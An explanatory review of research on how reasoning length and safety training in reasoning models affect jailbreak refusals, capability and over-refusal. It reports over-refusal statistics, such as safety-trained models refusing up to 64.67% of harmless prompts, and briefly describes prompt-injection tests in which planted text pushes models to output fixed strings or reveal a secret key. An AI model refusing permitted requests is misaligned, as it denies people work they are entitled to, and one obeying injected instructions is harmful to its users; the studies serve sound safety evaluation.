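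In the Less-Thinking curves for both s1.1-32B and QwQ-32B, the best cut-off differed between benchmarks, and the full trace was seldom the best setting. The preprint reports the same pattern for other models. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that models need to adapt their reasoning to the task, but part of the pattern could be chance. Each curve compares eight settings, including no trace and the full trace, so the full trace would be best only about one time in eight even if length made no difference. To show a dependable gain, the researchers would need to choose a cut-off on one set of prompts and test it on another.

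Less-Thinking and Summary-Thinking also save no computation as carried out here, because the model must write its full trace before anyone can cut or summarise it. Summary-Thinking also requires running GPT-4o. Only Zero-Thinking reduces computation. The researchers choose the mode and apply it to a whole benchmark, so no model in the experiments adapts its reasoning, although the paper calls these modes "adaptive reasoning".

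### The same model under another judge

A month before the Harbin preprint, Jiang and colleagues tested three similar methods on six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. ZeroThink gives the model an empty trace. LessThink gives it a stock sentence saying that it can answer without much thought, so unlike the Harbin method, it doesn't need a full trace. MoreThink keeps the model reasoning by replacing the marker that ends the trace, optionally with a word such as "Wait". It stops after ten replacements or when the trace reaches 10,000 tokens.

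Each cell gives the percentage of safe responses on StrongREJECT and then on WildJailbreak.

| R1-Distill model | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 19.2 / 48.8 | 95.2 / 92.8 | 71.2 / 68.4 | 31.0 / 61.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 36.4 / 49.6 | 99.7 / 89.2 | 94.2 / 64.0 | 42.2 / 52.0 |
| Llama-8B | 46.6 / 48.8 | 99.7 / 96.8 | 98.1 / 70.8 | 61.3 / 52.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 42.8 / 54.8 | 99.7 / 97.6 | 99.4 / 81.2 | 73.2 / 57.6 |
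| Qwen-32B | 50.5 / 57.2 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 99.7 / 92.4 | 76.4 / 58.8 |
| Llama-70B | 55.3 / 67.2 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 99.7 / 94.8 | 86.9 / 73.6 |

Removing the reasoning made every model look safer, which supports the main Zero-Thinking result, but adding more reasoning did too. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, MoreThink raised the share of safe responses on StrongREJECT from 55.3% to 86.9%. The models' default reasoning was the least safe setting on both benchmarks, so safety didn't fall steadily as traces got longer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model that keeps reasoning has more chance to reconsider a dangerous line of thought.

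The two studies report very different scores for R1-Distill-Llama-70B. On StrongREJECT, Jiang and colleagues rate 55.3% of its default responses safe, while the Harbin group reports 89.17% refusals. On WildJailbreak, Jiang and colleagues report the higher figure, with 67.2% safe against the Harbin group's 28.25% refusals.

The judges' rules explain much of this. The Harbin rules count a useless reply as a refusal on StrongREJECT, which raises that score, and as compliance on WildJailbreak, which lowers that one. Llama-Guard instead judges whether the content is unsafe. Jiang and colleagues also judge trace and answer together, so a dangerous trace can spoil a response that ends in a refusal. (They used smaller samples too, with 310 StrongREJECT requests and 250 from WildJailbreak.)

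With the reasoning removed, the two studies nearly agree on StrongREJECT, at 99.17% and 99.7%. Presumably the model then writes plain refusals, which any judge would recognise. Part of the ZeroThink gain may still be an artefact, because Llama-Guard has less to flag when the trace is empty. In Jiang and colleagues' breakdown, 22.4% of StrongREJECT responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer, a substantial share but too small to account for most of the rise.

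Jiang and colleagues had some reason to choose Llama-Guard. They labelled 272 responses from reasoning models by hand and compared four automatic judges against those labels. Llama-Guard agreed with the labels 88.2% of the time, while searching for stock refusal phrases agreed only 70.2%. They did not include GPT-4o in this comparison, and all the responses were to StrongREJECT requests, so the test doesn't establish which study is more accurate on disguised requests.

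### Evidence that more reasoning can help

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI had found that o1-preview and o1-mini generally resisted attacks better when they spent more computation on reasoning. In one task, the attacker planted text meant to make the model answer 42 to an arithmetic problem. In another, the model looked up a fact on a website containing instructions to output "COMPROMISED". More reasoning often drove the attacks' success rate towards zero, although the models had not been trained against them.

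Extra reasoning helped most clearly where the rule was unambiguous. It did not reliably prevent misuse, because attackers could often word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the policy. The Harbin group tested misuse requests, so this exception applies to them.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same in 12 open models, using reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model is reading. QwQ-32B ignored such instructions about 35% of the time with the smallest budget and 75% with the largest. It also got better at not revealing a secret key in its prompt. On openly harmful requests, the models' refusal rates barely changed. This is consistent with the Harbin results, in which QwQ-32B's StrongREJECT score changed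 by only 3 points when it stopped reasoning.

Wu and colleagues also judged the traces alone, and these became less safe as they grew. Their explanation is simple probability. If every token has at least a chance *p* of introducing something harmful, a trace of *L* tokens contains harmful material with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>

With *p* at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In practice, the risk per token is unlikely to stay constant, since a model that has settled on refusing is less likely to add harmful details. Still, by this argument, traces can become more dangerous as they get longer, even if the answers stay as safe as before. Whether this matters depends partly on whether users can read the trace.

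The results may conflict because models differ in how well they resist attacks without extra reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, and reports larger gains in models that were already robust. This would fit the strong results for OpenAI's models, which had learned safety policies in training. Distilled models that had lost much of their tendency to refuse would gain less.

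Qwen3 models allow a cleaner test than Zero-Thinking because their developers built in a switch for reasoning. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested them on 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts, again with Llama-Guard as judge. Turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% at 14 billion and from 30.9% to 41.5% at 32 billion. The Harbin study found an effect in the same direction but far larger, at 49 points for QwQ-32B and 61 for R1-Distill-Llama-70B. *SafeRBench* (2025), which also covers Qwen3, reports that reasoning made mid-sized models safer and only the smallest and largest riskier. Because tests of the same model family disagree on whether reasoning makes models safer or riskier, they are not a good basis for a general rule.

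### Refusing harmless requests

None of these comparisons shows whether a model that refuses more has better judgement. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) addressed this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* by testing four newer open models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and took the majority outcome.

No model handled both harmless and harmful requests better when it reasoned. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, tended to refuse more of both. For the first three, removing the reasoning would therefore raise a safety score like the Harbin group's while making the model refuse more harmless requests. This is good reason to suspect that the Zero-Thinking gains also came with more refusals of harmless requests, although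 the models are different and the effects here were smaller, with at least 70% of prompts keeping the same outcome.

Ri and colleagues also found that much of the decision whether to refuse comes early in the trace. A simple classifier, given a model's internal state at the first token of its trace, could predict whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88% (guessing would give 50%). The researchers then kept the first fifth of a trace and sampled several continuations. On average, these agreed about as closely as if 95 in 100 had reached the same decision. This fits the large effect of a single restored sentence on the OpenThinker models, and suggests that cutting a trace late will seldom change whether a model refuses.

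Adding a safety reminder at the start of the reasoning trace reduced compliance with harmful requests but increased refusals of harmless ones. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, one such method cut compliance from 70.6% to 30.7% and raised refusals from 21.2% to 49.1%.

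## Training models to reason for the right length

In all of these experiments, someone other than the model decides how much it reasons. A more practical remedy would be to train the model to judge this for itself, and Zhao and colleagues end their preprint with suggestions for doing so, though they test none of them. For distillation, they recommend more varied training data. They also recommend continual-learning methods, which protect old abilities by limiting how training changes the model or by giving new skills separate parameters. They point to earlier work that mixed short reasoning traces with long ones, and to RL rewards that penalise length. Boizard and colleagues provide some support for varied data. They found that training on traces from many subjects improved performance on general tasks, while training on purely mathematical traces mostly didn't.

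### Efficiency Steering

In June 2025, several of the same researchers returned to reasoning length in *Exploring and Exploiting the Inherent Efficiency within Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025). They had reasoning models attempt each of 7,500 mathematics problems eight times, then compared the shortest and longest correct traces. The longest was often more than twice as long as the shortest. On the hardest problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's shortest correct traces averaged about 3,000 tokens and its longest over 6,000. The longest traces contained "Wait" about three times as often (33.7 times versus 10.9), so much of the extra text was probably the model questioning its own work.

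The researchers conclude that the models can reason more briefly than they usually do. This is only partly convincing, because any eight attempts will vary in length, and the researchers picked the shortest correct one after checking the answers. A model can't make that selection when it starts writing, so it needs something that makes a short, correct trace more likely from the outset.

Their first method, Efficiency Steering, does this without any training. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as its activations. The researchers collected 1,000 short and 1,000 long correct traces on school-level mathematics problems and recorded the activations at the end of each. They then subtracted one average from the other:

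*v* = mean of the short traces − mean of the long traces

When the model receives a new problem, they add a multiple of *v* to its activations at the last token of the prompt, in one chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the original list of numbers and *λ* sets the strength. A larger *λ* gives shorter traces, and a negative one gives longer traces.

Steering shortened the output in all 28 comparisons, which covered seven models and four mathematics tests. Accuracy rose in 24 of them and never fell by more than 1.7 points. The researchers chose *λ* separately for each model by trial and error. If they did so on the test problems, some of the gains in accuracy could be luck, but the reductions in length are too consistent to be luck.

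### A reward for short correct answers

The second method, Self-Rewarded Efficiency RL, changes the model through training. The model writes eight responses to a problem, and each one receives a reward:

*r* = *c* − 0.001 × max(0, *L* − *L*<sub>min</sub>)

The value of *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *L* is the length of the trace in tokens, and *L*<sub>min</sub> is the length of the shortest correct trace among the eight. The target therefore adjusts to each problem, and the researchers don't have to set a fixed limit.

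The length penalty can outweigh the reward for a correct answer. Suppose the shortest correct trace has 1,000 tokens. A correct answer with 2,000 tokens then scores 1 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with 1,000 tokens, and a correct answer with 3,000 tokens scores −1. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, so it can discourage a correct answer for being long.

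The table gives accuracy in per cent, then average length in tokens, for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20 / 3,496 | 79.97 / 6,358 | 49.17 / 10,199 | 35.00 / 10,518 |
| Efficiency Steering | 92.60 / 2,560 | 80.27 / 4,829 | 50.00 / 7,828 | 41.67 / 7,983 |
| Self-Rewarded Efficiency RL | 86.80 / 1,168 | 79.07 / 3,189 | 51.67 / 6,582 | 40.83 / 6,405 |

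On MATH-500, steering cut the length by about a quarter without lowering accuracy. RL cut it by two-thirds, but accuracy fell by 5.4 points. The other three models trained with RL shortened their output by roughly half on this test and lost at most a point of accuracy, so RL may have shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning too much. In a separate analysis of this model, accuracy began to fall after about 30 training steps, while the traces kept getting shorter. On AIME 2025, accuracy dropped from 39% to 32% between steps 30 and 70.

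Zhao and colleagues describe these results more positively than their table supports. They say the model lost less than 2 points on MATH-500 and that its AMC score rose to 81.63, but the table shows a slight fall on AMC. Still, it looks possible to shorten reasoning in mathematics substantially with little loss of accuracy.

All four tests are mathematical, however, so they provide no evidence that safety or instruction following recovers. There is some reason to doubt that either would, since removing s1.1-32B's entire trace restored little of its loss on IFEval, and Ri and colleagues' results suggest that trimming the later part of a trace seldom changes whether a model refuses.

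### Models that choose whether to reason

A length penalty pushes every trace to be shorter. Other researchers have trained models to decide whether a problem needs a trace. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes two such methods from 2025, AdaptThink and AutoThink, which each roughly halved the response length of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B while keeping or improving its accuracy.

The main difficulty is routing collapse, in which the model ends up using only one mode. If answering directly earns slightly more reward at first, the model uses it more often, training reinforces it more often, and reasoning eventually disappears. Direct answers can disappear in the same way. *Learning When to Think* counters this by forcing the model to use every mode early in training, capping the length of each, and penalising an unbalanced mix.

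When the training works, the model's choice of whether to reason follows difficulty fairly well. The model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 problems but reasoned more often on the harder AIME problems. *Ada-RS* (2026) applies the idea to tool calls, in which a model sends a request to another program. After simple preference training, Qwen3-8B still reasoned every time, but filtering the training examples for efficiency made it reason far less often.

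In *AdaReason*, Wang, Chen and colleagues let the user set the budget instead. They train five small sets of extra parameters, each suited to a different length, and blend them when the model runs. Across a science test and a coding test, the original model averaged 61.5% with 5,047 tokens, while the shortest setting averaged 57.9% with 1,454.

These methods train models on tasks whose results a program can check. A model can learn from correct sums when it could safely skip the reasoning, but not whether to think longer about a disguised request for a weapon. The training would also need examples and rewards for safety.

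### Safety training and its cost

Jiang and colleagues built a set of safety examples, also called SafeChain, that contain reasoning. They took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, spread evenly over its four categories, two of which are harmless. R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered each prompt five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random, which left 40,000 examples. For comparison, they paired the same prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model, without reasoning traces.

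Fine-tuning R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on SafeChain raised its share of safe responses on StrongREJECT from 36.4% to 53.4%. Fine-tuning it on the ordinary answers raised that share to 95.2%, but cut its score on LiveCodeBench, a demanding programming test, from 39.3% to 14.5%. With SafeChain, the LiveCodeBench score was almost unchanged at 39.6%.

The researchers write that SafeChain preserves performance on every benchmark, although one model's AIME 2024 score fell from 40.0% to 33.3%, or two problems out of 30. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained eight problems on the same test, so neither change means much. The researchers also used Llama-Guard both to select the training examples and to judge the results. This is a more serious weakness, because part of the safety gain could come from matching that classifier's classifications.

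In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) disagree that such training has no downside. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, the model that lost the most in the Harbin study, on 1,000 safety examples, using SafeChain for one version and DirectRefusal for the other. DirectRefusal is their own dataset, in which every harmful question gets the same short trace and a refusal. The harmful score is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

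| Model | Average of three reasoning tests | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (source) | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 |

In the first two rows, training in reasoning made the model much less safe, which confirms the Harbin finding with different prompts and a different judge. In the third row, training on direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax. Each round of training damaged what the previous one had taught, so catastrophic forgetting seems a better explanation than any basic conflict between reasoning and safety.

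Training on SafeChain lowered this model's reasoning score by 7 points, which contradicts Jiang and colleagues' claim that it does no harm. But Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 of its examples, all with harmful prompts, whereas the full dataset also includes harmless ones. On R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the same examples lowered the score on GPQA, a science test, by just one point, though they also improved safety less. The researchers suggest that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. SafeChain's examples would resemble R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's writing because another R1-Distill model wrote them.

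The harmful score also doesn't measure over-refusal. One question the researchers present as harmful asks for "the f word" in Spanish, which many people would be happy for a model to provide. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that after DirectRefusal training, the smallest Qwen3 model refused 83.6% of harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of questions that only sound dangerous.

### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

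OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues introduced in December 2024, trains models to reason about safety. The developers first show a model a written safety policy and collect traces in which it applies the policy to a request. They then fine-tune on the best traces with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model has to recall the rules. Finally, they apply RL with a judge that can see the policy. Guan and colleagues reported that this made OpenAI's models harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

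If so, long reasoning needn't reduce safety, provided the model also learns to reason about safety. A comparison of 32 open models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) is consistent with this. The three that best resisted attacks were all reasoning models: two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, and a Qwen3 model. The paper credits the models' reasoning, but because the models were trained differently, the ranking can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of everything else their developers did. The paper also warns that distillation may weaken safety.

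The ranking also does not account for over-refusal, which increased in GPT-OSS-20B, the safest of the 32, when Ri and colleagues let it reason. They also found that several methods of training reasoning models for safety mainly pushed the models towards over-refusal. The reasoning traces sometimes appeared to switch between refusing and complying. In about 74% of these cases, though, at least 95% of the answers sampled just before the switch already agreed on whether to refuse. Text that reads like careful thought about safety may therefore have little influence on the outcome.

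### Protecting reasoning during safety training

The most direct test of the Harbin group's continual-learning suggestion came in November 2026. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train a model on safety and reasoning together using RL. At each step, they calculate one direction of change that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety update:

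*g̃*<sub>s</sub> = *g*<sub>s</sub> − (min(0, *g*<sub>s</sub> · *g*<sub>r</sub>) / ‖*g*<sub>r</sub>‖²) *g*<sub>r</sub>

Here *g*<sub>s</sub> and *g*<sub>r</sub> are the safety and reasoning directions. For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, and reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0) and safety in the direction (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. The formula changes the safety update to (0, 2), which removes the part that would undo reasoning. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, and it applies only to abilities that the reasoning examples cover.

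R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only slightly, from 65.50 to 64.82, though its LiveCodeBench score fell by 6 points. Its rate of safe responses on WildJailbreak rose from 53.2% to 98.4%. The projection itself contributed little. Without it, the model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and about one point lower on LiveCodeBench. Mixing reasoning problems into the safety training probably did much to preserve these scores.

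Sun and colleagues also measured how often their own model refused harmless prompts, and how often the same model did so after other safety training, including two earlier methods, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1.

| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Safe responses to harmful prompts (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 51.68 | 4.67 |
| SafeChain | 59.32 | 2.00 |
| STAR-1 | 94.26 | 35.00 |
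| RealSafe-R1 | 97.05 | 64.67 |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 98.99 | 47.67 |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 96.05 | 22.33 |

Every method that made the model very safe also made it refuse far more harmless prompts. Adding harmless examples to SAVeR²'s training data cut these refusals by more than half, but the model still refused almost five times as many harmless prompts as before safety training. The safety scores in the paper's main results match the version trained without these examples, so the model that nearly kept its reasoning average appears to be the one that refused 47.67% of harmless prompts. SafeChain's small safety improvement looks better given that it did not increase over-refusal.

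Other work from 2026 supports keeping safety examples close to what the model would already write. In *ThinkSafe*, the model generates these examples itself. On Qwen3-4B, the rate of harmful responses on one benchmark fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%, so a safety tax is avoidable in at least some cases. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also cites evidence that shorter safety traces balance safety and reasoning better, and it cites a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

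### Reasoning modes in 2026

Several developers now offer reasoning as a setting within one model. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) lists Qwen3-32B and three of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models as able to answer with or without it. Anthropic describes both an extended and an adaptive thinking mode for the later Claude Opus 4.6. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that the "off" setting in released hybrid models is closer to a milder form of reasoning than to direct answering, so comparing the two settings may understate the effect of reasoning.

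*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The rate of open refusal changed by at most 1.5 percentage points in any of them. But with reasoning on, Qwen3-32B gave fewer bare refusals (8.9% against 18.3%) and more ethical explanations. In the Harbin study, by contrast, Zero-Thinking had raised refusals of disguised requests by as much as 61 points.

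The large effect seen in 2025 therefore doesn't appear in these newer models, at least on ordinary refusals. Jailbreak prompts may still produce a smaller effect, as they did for Qwen3 models in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. A steady refusal rate also doesn't rule out a change in over-refusal.

Developers measure both over-refusal and harmful answers in their own reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Its summary doesn't separate the results by thinking mode, so it can't show what reasoning contributes, but it does suggest that a capable reasoning model can do well on both counts.

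Some tension between safety and helpfulness still remains. Anthropic reports that in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. In Anthropic's general tests, Claude Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.27% of harmful requests and refused 0.71% of harmless ones. Claude Mythos Preview refused fewer harmless requests (0.06%), but also responded harmlessly to fewer harmful ones (97.84%). These two models differ by less than two percentage points on each measure, compared with the tens of points that separate the small open models after safety training.
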